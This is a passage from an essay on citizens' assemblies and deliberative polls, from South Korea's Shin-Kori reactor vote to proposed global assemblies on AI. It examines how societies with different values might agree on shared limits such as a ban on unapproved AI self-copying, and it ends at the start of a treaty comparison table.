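During South Korea's 2017 presidential campaign, Moon Jae-in promised to cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors near Ulsan. When he took office, the project was 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. His government suspended construction in July and set up a committee to run a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss a question. Moon said he would follow the result "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction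 gets go-ahead*).

According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It invited 500, chosen at random within groups defined by gender, age and opinion of the reactors. Of these, 478 attended the orientation and 471 voted.

The panel had 33 days. Members received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the figures in those chapters but not the other arguments. After 11 online lectures, members met for three days in October. They heard presentations from both sides and split into groups of nine or ten for four 60-minute discussions. An equal split would give each person six or seven minutes per discussion, but the groups spent part of the hour agreeing on a single question for each side. Many members complained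 that they had too little time to talk.

In the final survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. A Gallup poll of 1,004 people in July found 37% for construction and 41% against, according to Aju Business Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors*. Comparing the two results directly overstates the rise in support, because the July poll included people with no view. Among those with a view, 47% supported construction in July.

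Much of the movement came from people who had been undecided. Kim, Lee and Ngumo, who work at a nuclear-industry graduate school, report in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (2019) that the number of undecided members fell from about 130 before the three-day meeting to about 13 afterwards. Most of the initially undecided members chose completion. World Nuclear News reports in *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* that support grew in every age group, and fastest among people in their twenties and thirties.

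The same members also voted on the future of nuclear power, and 53.2% wanted less of it, 35.5% the same amount and 9.7% more. Japanese newspapers reported the panel's result as a public rejection of Moon's plan to phase out nuclear power. In *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, Isozaki (2018) concludes from the two votes that members wanted to move away from nuclear power but thought renewable energy could not replace it immediately. Without the second question, the panel would have seemed to endorse a policy that most members opposed.

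Moon accepted the verdict on 22 October and said his government would approve no further reactors. Many environmental groups said they respected the decision, while opposition parties demanded an apology for the suspension, which had cost about 100 billion won. Starting in 2018, a group of residents from the surrounding regions watched the construction and made suggestions. The group had 50 members in its fifth year, according to The Asia Business Daily.

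The reactors should run until 2082, but the panel's preference for less nuclear power guided policy for less than five years. President Yoon Suk-yeol's government, which took office in May 2022, scrapped the phase-out that July and set out to raise nuclear power's share. In February 2025 South Korea finalised an electricity plan with two new large reactors and a small one. Public opinion had also moved by early 2026, when more than six in ten South Koreans supported building the new reactors, as Financial News (2026) reported. Such reversals matter for any limit on technology, because a foreign government that relied on the panel's preference in 2017 would have been wrong by 2022.

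The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) noted that the organisers gave little weight to the residents around the plant, although almost 4 million people live within 30 kilometres of it. Other critics complained that stopping construction before the vote had put pressure on the panel to reject the reactors, but the panel did not reject them.

The order of the speakers may also have influenced members' views. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, two nuclear engineers, Kim and Yim (2018), analysed what members wrote about the steps that should follow the decision. Local people and businesses were the third most common subject, with 189 mentions, although the online lectures had spent about five seconds on relocating and compensating residents. Just before the final survey, however, the reactors' opponents had given a presentation about families near another plant who were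 camping in tents to demand relocation. Kim and Yim conclude that members gave too much weight to the last thing they heard. That is plausible, but members may have thought of local residents without this prompt when the survey asked what should happen next. Organisers could test this by giving different groups the same presentations in a different order.

When Japan's government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, support for abolition rose significantly, according to *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*. This is a counterexample to the idea that weeks of expert briefings make people favour whatever technology the experts work on.

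A large majority settles little if the losing side thinks the wrong people voted, which was a problem in another South Korean decision about nuclear power. In 2020 a review committee reported 81.4% support among residents for storing more nuclear waste at the Wolsong plant. Opponents called the process invalid because it had excluded people from neighbouring Ulsan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*.

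### A jury with a personal stake

In September 2022 a citizens' jury met for four days at the Wellcome Genome Campus in England to consider embryo editing. British law forbids implanting an edited human embryo in a womb. The jurors had to decide whether the government should, under any circumstances, consider changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions. All 21 jurors had experience of a genetic condition, either their own or a relative's. Seventeen voted yes, with conditions on safety and oversight, and four voted no.

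This was the opposite of the Cambridge approach, in which Sullivan had tried to avoid people with an interest in the outcome. People who live with a genetic disease know what a treatment would be worth, and the four refusals show that they do not all want the same thing. The vote does not represent the consent of the British public, because the jury excluded people from unaffected families. Research and patient organisations convened the jury, so no minister had promised to act on the vote.

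### Deliberations on AI

All of these panels considered whether an activity should go ahead at all, while deliberations on AI have dealt mainly with how people and companies should use it.

The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 residents and 734 answered a survey. Of these, 177 volunteered for all four days, and a weighted lottery, with substitutes for people who dropped out, produced 40 members. Volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The lottery corrected the difference in education (university graduates made up 49% of volunteers but 38% of members) but hardly changed the political one.

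In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate the development of AI strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 members chose their own issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent audit body to check ethical compliance. In the preamble they wrote that AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics, and they asked for limits on the decisions AI systems make by themselves. Such limits would restrict what a system may do, not only how people use it. But no proposal would pause AI development or cap its scale, and two asked for more support for AI research.

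The members may simply have preferred this, but the briefing may also have influenced them. The main lecturer, Marcel Salathé, came from the centre that organised the assembly and paid for part of it, and the report does not identify any speaker as an advocate of slowing AI. In one proposal, the members called for lasting funding for AI research and development and gave EPFL as an example of a recipient. In an exit survey, they rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they felt fairly treated. On average they had become more favourable to AI, but it is unknown what they would have proposed after a lecture by someone who wanted a halt.

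Companies are more closely involved in the forums run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), by the lab's associate director, describes two forums with Meta in which 1,500 people from six countries discussed AI chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They accepted a range of uses for chatbots so long as people were properly informed. Siu also announced a forum on agents with several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. She thinks voluntary experiments are insufficient and wants the public to have a regular role in governing technology, but her aim is "not to slow innovation, but to ground it in lived experience". The agenda left little room for the view that agents should not be built yet.

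The European Commission's panel on democratic resilience was broader and dealt less with AI, which was one topic among many, alongside political transparency, social media, education and crisis preparedness. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times between September and November 2026 and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, The Brussels Times reported. The Commission's summary, which Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE* reproduces, refers to managing the risks of new technologies so that citizens can enjoy their benefits, but mentions no limit on developing them.

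Where the work is done may be part of the explanation. Cambridge could close a laboratory inside its boundaries, and Moon could stop a building site. A Swiss assembly that demanded a cap on the largest AI models would be addressing companies in California and China, over which Swiss authorities have little power. Assembly members who want to be useful will tend to propose things their own government can do. If so, the fact that their reports don't propose a cap is weak evidence that the public does not want one.

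### Counting what governments adopted

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the usual example of a citizens' panel influencing law. Ninety-nine residents, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the constitutional clause that prohibited nearly all abortions. Sixty-four per cent of those voting favoured legal abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee narrowed the proposal to abortion on request in the first 12 weeks, and in May 2018 a referendum removed the clause with 66.4% of the vote. Lafont feared that members of such panels might move far from the views of other voters. The similar majorities suggest that these members had not, although the two votes were on different questions.

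President Emmanuel Macron asked the 150 residents in France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. In June 2020 they gave him 149 proposals. He accepted all but three, and those he rejected included a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

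How many of the proposals France adopted depends on what counts as adoption. Ministers counted measures that were partly in force or on the way. In March 2021, while the main climate bill was still before parliament, the environmental news site Reporterre counted only proposals that the government had taken up unaltered. Alina Averchenkova, Arnaud Koehl and Graham Smith traced the proposals through later policy and, in results published in 2024, put modified measures in a separate category. The members met in February 2021 to grade the government's response.

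| Who judged | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Proposals wholly or partly in force, or under way | More than half |
| Reporterre, 2021 | Proposals taken up unaltered | About 10% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2024 | Full and modified adoption, counted separately | About 20% in full and 50% modified |
| Convention members, 2021 | Their own opinion of the government's response | 3.3 out of 10 |

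These figures are compatible. If half the proposals survive in a weaker form, a minister can say that most were adopted, while a member can say that most were not adopted as written. The counts also treat all proposals as equal, although a rule on home insulation might save far more carbon than one on advertising. Since Macron had set a target in tonnes, the best measure would be the share of the planned emission cuts that the adopted versions deliver. That would require a separate estimate for each proposal, and the people making them would disagree too.

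### Why some recommendations are followed

What officials promise beforehand matters, and so does whether they can keep the promise. Moon could restart construction by himself. Macron promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but he needed parliament to pass the bill, and the plan failed in 2021 because the two chambers could not agree on the wording. When officials promise only to listen, it is hard to say that they have broken their word. The European panel's recommendations will "inform" the Commission's work, but as iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* explains, handing them over does not in itself create new rules. An earlier European panel, on fairness between generations, did lead to a Commission strategy, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly*, though a strategy is still far from a law.

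A narrow question also helps. Cambridge and South Korea each had to decide whether a particular activity should resume, and that kind of decision is hard to implement only in part. A list of 149 proposals lets officials adopt the easy ones and weaken the others. After the Irish assembly advised on abortion, much the same members discussed other subjects under the same rules, but their advice on fixed-term parliaments and the conduct of referendums led to little action. The quality of the process is unlikely to explain the difference. Irish politicians had an urgent reason to settle abortion and no comparable reason to change how they call elections.

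Claudia Chwalisz emphasises what happens after the vote in an essay summarised in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025). Paris has a permanent citizens' assembly whose members draft measures with city legislators, and she argues that this collaboration makes policy more durable. Cambridge had something similar in its Biohazards Committee, which kept visiting laboratories long after the review board had reported.

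Adoption is an imperfect sign of influence, since a government may adopt what it wanted all along. The evidence is strongest when officials act against their declared position, which is why Shin-Kori is more persuasive than Ireland, where polls had long shown support for some change. But Moon's pledge had become expensive and unpopular, so the panel may have just given him a respectable way to drop it, and we can't know what he would have done without it.

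### Missing cases and missing comparisons

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected nearly 300 deliberative processes for its 2020 report *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, but could track what happened to the recommendations in only 55. In about three-quarters of those, authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations. If only a third of the untracked cases did as well, the share across all the processes would be close to 40%. Authorities that ignored a panel have little reason to publish the fact, so the true share may be closer to 40% than to three-quarters.

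Comparison groups are also rare. Organisers would have to survey a similar group that did not attend, at the same times and with the same questions, to learn how deliberation itself changes opinions. South Korea broadcast debates on national television while its panel was studying, so some members might have changed their minds because of what they watched at home. The Swiss exit survey covered 39 of the 40 members and had no comparison group. Organisers also do much of the reporting on their own events, as Siu does for Stanford's forums and EPFL for its assembly.

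Evidence is scarcest on limits that rivals would have to agree on together. Cambridge, Ireland and South Korea each decided only for themselves. The European panel included people from 27 countries but advised a single authority. None of these panels had to recommend a restriction that would take effect only if a competitor also accepted it, or say what should happen if the competitor cheated.

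## Can societies with different values set one limit?

Rivals can agree on a limit to a technology without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a free society can last even though its members will never agree about religion or morality, because they can support the same basic political rules for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic may defend freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may defend it because he thinks the state should stay out of religion.

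Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus have moral reasons of their own for the rule, and would keep it even if they became the stronger side. The difference matters for AI because the balance of power between rivals can shift within months. A government that accepts inspectors only because it is behind may expel them when it takes the lead.

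The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who disagree about justice in general often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it, by setting the deeper question aside. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept the same abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, nearly everyone supports equality before the law, but people disagree about whether it allows hiring quotas.

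The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows how much people can agree on when they don't have to give their reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, but the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. Rawls also expected only limited agreement between countries, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he proposed a short list of principles, such as keeping treaties and respecting basic human rights, that undemocratic but "decent" societies could also accept.

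### One ban, three defences

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. A narrower version would forbid an AI system to start a copy of itself on any computer without the owner's approval.

A government preoccupied with security would defend this ban because a program that spreads by itself could enter military networks, where officers might mistake it for a foreign attack. A religious community might defend it out of a belief that people must answer to God for what they make, and that nobody answers for an AI that multiplies without anyone's decision. A government that puts economic development first would defend it because unapproved copies use up computing power that local firms and hospitals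 have paid for, and because investors avoid a country that cannot secure its data centres.

None of the three has to accept the others' reasons, but they have to agree on which cases the ban covers. Cloud companies start extra copies of a model automatically when demand rises, and the development-minded government would want that to continue. The ban allows it because the owner of the servers has approved it in advance. The security-minded government has a harder choice, since its generals may want a cyberweapon that copies itself through an enemy's computers. They would call the copying authorised because they ordered it, but the enemy owns the computers and has not approved it.

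If the negotiators had written only "without authorization", all three parties could have signed, only to discover later that they meant different things by it. With the precise wording, the generals must give up the weapon or refuse to sign. If their government signs only from fear of retaliation, its support is a modus vivendi, and the other parties should rely more on inspection than on its stated reasons.

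### A minimum rather than a code

Every party would keep the ban on unapproved copying as a shared minimum, and each society would make its own rules beyond that. One country could forbid AI companions for children while its neighbour subsidises them. A uniform code would instead settle such questions for everyone, including what a chatbot may tell a teenager about sex or religion.

Countries also differ over how much harm is worth accepting. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin replies that most people would refuse that trade, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans, from across the political spectrum, supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. That looks like an overlapping consensus within one country, but the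 poll question was about standards in general, so the result doesn't show which standards people would accept.

A reasonable test is to include in the minimum only harms that a country cannot keep out by its own rules. Indonesia can block a chatbot that offends its citizens, but not a virus that someone designed with AI help in another country, and it may be unable to keep out an AI system that has escaped. Under this test, each society would still decide most of what people dispute about AI. The test is imperfect, because a poor country may lack the means to block even a chatbot, and a government may claim that foreign ideas are a harm it cannot keep out.

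Frazier's proposed system combines a shared limit with a choice of values. Companies, research groups and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit an AI constitution. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check that each submission had the key components and posed no undue risks. A council of randomly chosen Americans would then approve three, and developers could pick any of them. Between countries, a treaty would take the place of the government check, and each country could approve whatever constitutions it liked within the treaty's limits.

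### The first worldwide assembly

If the minimum is to bind everyone, people outside the two leading AI powers have a claim to help write it. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis was the first attempt at a citizens' assembly for the whole world. Its organisers used a computer to pick 100 places at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Organisations near each place recruited several candidates, often by approaching people in the street or at their doors. A second lottery, adjusted for opinion about climate change as well as the usual demographic traits, chose 100 members.

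Members spent about 68 hours learning and deliberating, mostly through video calls and interpreters. Local hosts helped those who had no computer or could not read the materials. In November 2021 the members presented a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. In it, they supported the Paris climate agreement, called for a right to a healthy environment and asked states to make serious environmental destruction a crime. They also asked countries that had caused more of the damage to bear more of the burden.

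Critics found the declaration too general to apply. A negotiator who accepts that burdens should be fair still does not know whether India should stop building coal plants in 2030 or 2045. Sunstein identified this weakness in abstract agreements. The members had little chance of avoiding it because their question was how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, which invites principles rather than a ruling on particular experiments like the one in Cambridge.

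The assembly's size also limited what it could represent. Each of its 100 members stood for about 80 million people. A group of that size that matches the world's population has about 18 members from China, 18 from India, four from the United States and none from most countries. That distribution is fair to individuals, but the group's endorsement would be unlikely to persuade the US Senate to accept a limit on American companies.

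Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024) describes a conference on turning the experiment into a permanent institution. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting one up, which would start with climate and the 2025 COP30 conference. They wanted it to take on AI as well, because few members of the public had been heard in the debate.

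### Plans for deliberating about AI

In 2024, Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, interviewed specialists and ran workshops on what such an assembly could do for AI. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five designs, and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) adds detail on how some of them would work.

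| Design | What citizens would do | Where the results would go |
|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and scientific reports | Deliberate on what governments and scientists have produced | International AI summits |
| Independent global assembly | Write consensus reports | The public and policymakers, with a cultural campaign to spread them |
| Distributed dialogues | Meet locally under a common framework | A combined global report, and local decision-makers |
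| Collective intelligence | Discuss on digital platforms, in large numbers | Companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | Take up AI in assemblies that already exist | Whoever runs those assemblies |

The distributed dialogues seem the most promising way to choose a mutual limit. People in Kenya and Brazil would discuss the same question in their own languages, and the results would show where they agreed. A commissioning body would be cheaper, but it would depend on the subjects other assemblies were already discussing. For example, it could pay a standing climate assembly to consider the environmental effects of AI. Reviewing a summit is useful only if the governments there have proposed something definite enough to review.

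Connected by Data is also the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the General Assembly created in 2025. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and, at the end of that month, sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. The results would influence the Dialogue only if the governments taking part agreed to consider them.

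In August 2026 Landemore proposed a faster route in three tiers. In the first, AI companies would use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI would turn the answers into a draft global constitution. In the second tier, people from around the world would deliberate together online, with AI facilitators, and test and correct the draft. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, convened by the UN, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

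Drafting first and deliberating later hedges against uncertainty about when dangerous systems will arrive. If they arrive early, the world at least has a draft, and if they arrive later, slower deliberation can replace it. Landemore accepts that a text based on an unrepresentative group of users would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and were corrected later. This is only partly reassuring, since women waited generations for the correction. A draft can also become hard to change once companies have trained their models on it.

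Her constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and countries that stayed out could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. The constitution might provide the content of a later treaty. It would not by itself be a mutual limit, because nobody would have promised to keep it provided others did.

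In September, Landemore and Tang proposed a different role for a worldwide citizens' assembly, as a witness that all the rivals in the AI race would believe. They describe the race as a stag hunt and argue that trust between the rivals requires both verification and such a witness. Evaluators with access to AI companies' systems could do the verification. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. An assembly like this could decide which limit the evaluators should test for, so that the companies no longer set their own thresholds.

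The assembly could not check the tests itself. To be a useful witness, it would need direct access to the evaluators' findings, funding that no single government or company could withdraw, and the right to publish even when a host government objected. Chinese and American officials would each have to believe that the other country's evaluators had not misled the members. The members would also need rival experts to question, because otherwise the assembly would add little to the evaluators' own word.

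Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas earlier proposed replacing or supplementing OpenAI's board with a worldwide citizens' assembly, according to Democracy Without Borders. That would give the assembly's members real power, but only over one company, and its competitors could carry on as before.

### What AI does to a disagreement

All the fast plans depend on software to process more answers than people can read. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees this as a way to involve more than the previous limit of tens or hundreds of participants. How this affects moral disagreement depends on what the software counts as agreement.

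Polis, an open-source program, asks people to write short statements on a topic and vote on each other's. It groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that several groups support. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 80% of participants fall into a city group and 20% into a rural one. A statement that 95% of the city group and 10% of the rural group agree with has 78% support overall. Another, with the agreement of 70% of the city group and 65% of the rural group, has 69%. The first statement ranks higher in an ordinary count, but it scores only 0.095 when the rates are multiplied, compared with 0.455 for the second.

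Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the rural group from the majority and fits the idea of an overlapping consensus. It also favours vague statements, such as "AI should benefit humanity", because hardly anyone in either group objects to them. *Computing Consensus* argues that the technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of democracy. In Polis, the organisers choose the topic and participants cannot reply to one another, so nobody has to explain an objection or hear it answered.

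*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes a system built at Google DeepMind that uses people's objections to revise a group statement. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. A separate model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticise the winner, and the language model revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They all lived in the United Kingdom, so the experiment did not test disagreements as wide as those between countries. Members who approve the same statement may also agree on little beyond its wording.

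AI had a smaller role in Taiwan, where it only facilitated discussion. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do about fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes. According to Tang, who was digital minister at the time, organisers then chose 447 people to match the population and seated them at online tables of ten. Members had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further. Tang (2026) says that 85% endorsed the main package and the rest could live with it, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. These are an organiser's figures, and the fall also depended on the government making platforms act. But it is useful to count the people who could "live with it", because a shared limit needs terms that people can tolerate more than it needs their enthusiasm.

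A citizens' assembly in Seoul gave AI a less direct role in its decision. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that fifty randomly chosen residents of one district deliberated on climate policy while other citizens sent opinions through an online platform. AI sorted those opinions, showed which were widely shared and summarised them for the fifty members.

A worldwide consultation would need a summarizer that accurately represents values its makers do not hold. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some expressed more secular or more individualist values than any society in the survey. They also tended to understate the differences between societies. If a villager writes that copying a mind offends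 her ancestors, such a model might misclassify her objection under "privacy concerns".

Landemore would publish results by region instead of as one average. A consultation might then show that Europeans stress privacy and caution, while many people in Africa and India put development and control of their own data first. That helps if the regional summaries are accurate. To test them, organisers could have several models and a team of local readers summarise the same thousand answers, then ask the respondents which summary came closest to what they meant. If religious respondents rejected their summaries twice as often as secular ones did, the organisers would know that the summaries were biased against religious respondents.

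### The companies that carry the questions

Landemore chose the companies' platforms because of their reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Gemini and Meta AI have audiences of similar size. But these companies would be asking the public how to regulate them, and they could influence the wording, sample, summary and timing without falsifying any answers. For example, asking "What should AI never do?" produces a list of forbidden acts, whereas asking "Should companies stop building larger models?" could produce a demand that they halt.

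Earlier consultations left the companies free to decide what to do with the answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's usual version. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But in January 2026 a small team at Anthropic wrote Claude's new constitution, with help from the model and some outside experts. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says nothing came of it on the scale OpenAI could reach.

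Governments can also pressure the companies. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. A company facing such a threat would have a strong reason to avoid asking a billion users whether it should slow down. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to ask the questions there, under Chinese censorship. Roughly two billion people have no internet access.

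Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process, but to do that it would have to be involved before her final tier. An outside body could write the questions, draw the sample and hold the anonymised answers, leaving the companies only to deliver the messages. Even then, the complaint that she and Tang make about evaluators whom the companies engage also applies to her first tier, because a rival government has little reason to trust a consultation that the companies run.

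### Can members speak freely under an authoritarian government?

Authoritarian governments sometimes hold honest deliberations. In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo had 30 possible building projects and money for only some of them. Local officials held a deliberative poll of more than 200 randomly chosen residents with political scientists James Fishkin and Baogang He. After deliberating, the residents favoured sewage treatment over several projects that would have improved the town's image, and the local government funded their highest priorities.

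The officials had chosen a subject on which residents could disagree without challenging the Communist Party. Only some questions about AI would allow that. Chinese members could probably say what they thought about an AI system that copies itself, because no official doctrine depends on the answer, but they could not safely say that the police should stop using AI to identify protesters. If organisers treated silence on policing as consent, the shared minimum would permit a practice that some members were afraid to criticise.

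Secret ballots, private interviews and anonymity for members would help a little. Organisers could also look for suspicious uniformity. If 80% of Chinese citizens privately supported a proposal and 18 members voted independently, all 18 would vote yes only about 2% of the time. But unanimity would not prove pressure, since support may be higher than 80%. A cautious government could also hide pressure by telling a few members to dissent. The stronger protection is to exclude no subject in advance and to publish which questions members in each country declined to answer.

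Leaving out citizens of authoritarian states would be worse for a mutual limit on AI than including them. Excluding China alone would omit about a fifth of humanity and give its government an easy reason to dismiss the result. The assembly can report what members from these states said, but it should not claim to have measured what their fellow citizens would say if they were free.

### One permissive country

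An agreement among most countries can still fail if one of them allows what the others forbid. How badly it fails depends on the harm. Suppose 20 countries can each build a system that might escape, and each unregulated country has a 5% chance of an escape in a given year, independently of the others. Without a limit, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If 19 countries prevent escapes entirely and one does nothing, the chance is 5%, so the limit removes most of the risk even though it can't guarantee that no system escapes.

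But if all 20 projects moved to the permissive country and kept their old habits, the risk would return to 64%, and the other 19 countries would also lose the industry. How well a limit works therefore depends on whether the permissive country can offer what developers need, such as chips, electricity and engineers. A small permissive country without them would do much less damage than a permissive United States or China.

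The United States and China are the countries most likely to refuse a shared limit. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, told AI companies they could slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition" after Amodei called for a slower pace and urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

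Stopping a permissive country from taking risks with AI can be consistent with pluralism, because an escaped AI system could take from other societies the freedom that pluralism is meant to protect. The country's citizens may sincerely think that faster medicine is worth a higher risk, and outsiders would be overruling them. But a country that accepts a 5% risk for itself also imposes it on neighbours who might accept only 0.1%. This justifies interfering only with the activity that endangers those neighbours, not with how the country uses AI in its schools or courts.

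The permissive country also has a fair complaint if richer countries set the limit after they have already taken the benefits. A poor government that forgoes a technology gives up clinics and jobs its people still lack. The other parties could answer this complaint by sharing the safe uses of AI with that country and keeping to the same limit themselves. Otherwise, the "shared" limit would only be a preference imposed by the stronger countries.

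Countries can coerce others without using force. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's member states make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Companies in a permissive country could go on as before, but they would lose customers abroad. Restricting market access respects that country's right to choose more than attacking its data centres would. But it works only on products for sale, so it would not constrain a military project that needs no foreign customers.

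### The case for staying local

Some advocates of public participation think deliberation should start locally rather than with a world assembly. Eumans, for example, wants many small, local AI models instead of a single powerful one, following the principle of subsidiarity, that the lowest level of government able to handle a problem should do so. It also wants citizens to deliberate on the rules from the beginning, rather than in whatever time a slowdown allows. Local assemblies also have a nearby authority that can act on their recommendations, and their members don't need interpreters to argue.

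Societies with different values can use forms of decision-making that their people already trust. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites Swiss open-air assemblies, Indian village councils, East African public meetings and participatory budgeting in Brazil. An assembly chosen by lot is one tradition among several, and a community might reasonably prefer one in which elders speak first or everyone may attend. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* favors lasting publics, such as parties and movements, over temporary panels. Parties and movements rarely span the world, so a global assembly would have even less support behind it than a national one.

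Eumans concedes that local AI does not by itself resolve risks at the global frontier. A town can choose a modest model for its library and still be harmed by a dangerous one built on another continent. Local assemblies that consider only their own needs may also recommend conflicting limits, or none because they assume that nobody abroad would follow.

Organisers could avoid some of this by asking assemblies in every participating country which acts they would forbid at home if the other countries forbade them too. Each assembly could answer in its own way and for its own reasons, and negotiators would look for acts that appear on every list. The lists would have to include specific cases, such as the self-copying cyberweapon, or the negotiators would end up with another declaration.

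Requiring every assembly to agree would keep the common list short. If each of 20 assemblies has a 90% chance of forbidding a certain act, and they decide independently, all 20 will forbid it only about 12% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is about 82%. The list would include only acts that almost every society already finds intolerable, which suits a shared minimum. For more contested acts, negotiators would have to begin with the countries that can build the technology, and the rest of the world would bear the risk with less say.

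## Which treaties on dangerous technologies have held?

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and offered it to other countries in 1968. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required the other members never to acquire any. Almost every state joined anyway. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared there would be by 1975. A limit written by the strongest parties can therefore last, even if it is unfair.

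How well a limit works depends on provisions that get less attention than the ban itself, such as who may visit a site and who may declare that a member has cheated. The table compares these provisions in four agreements. Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

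| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Nuclear safeguards | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
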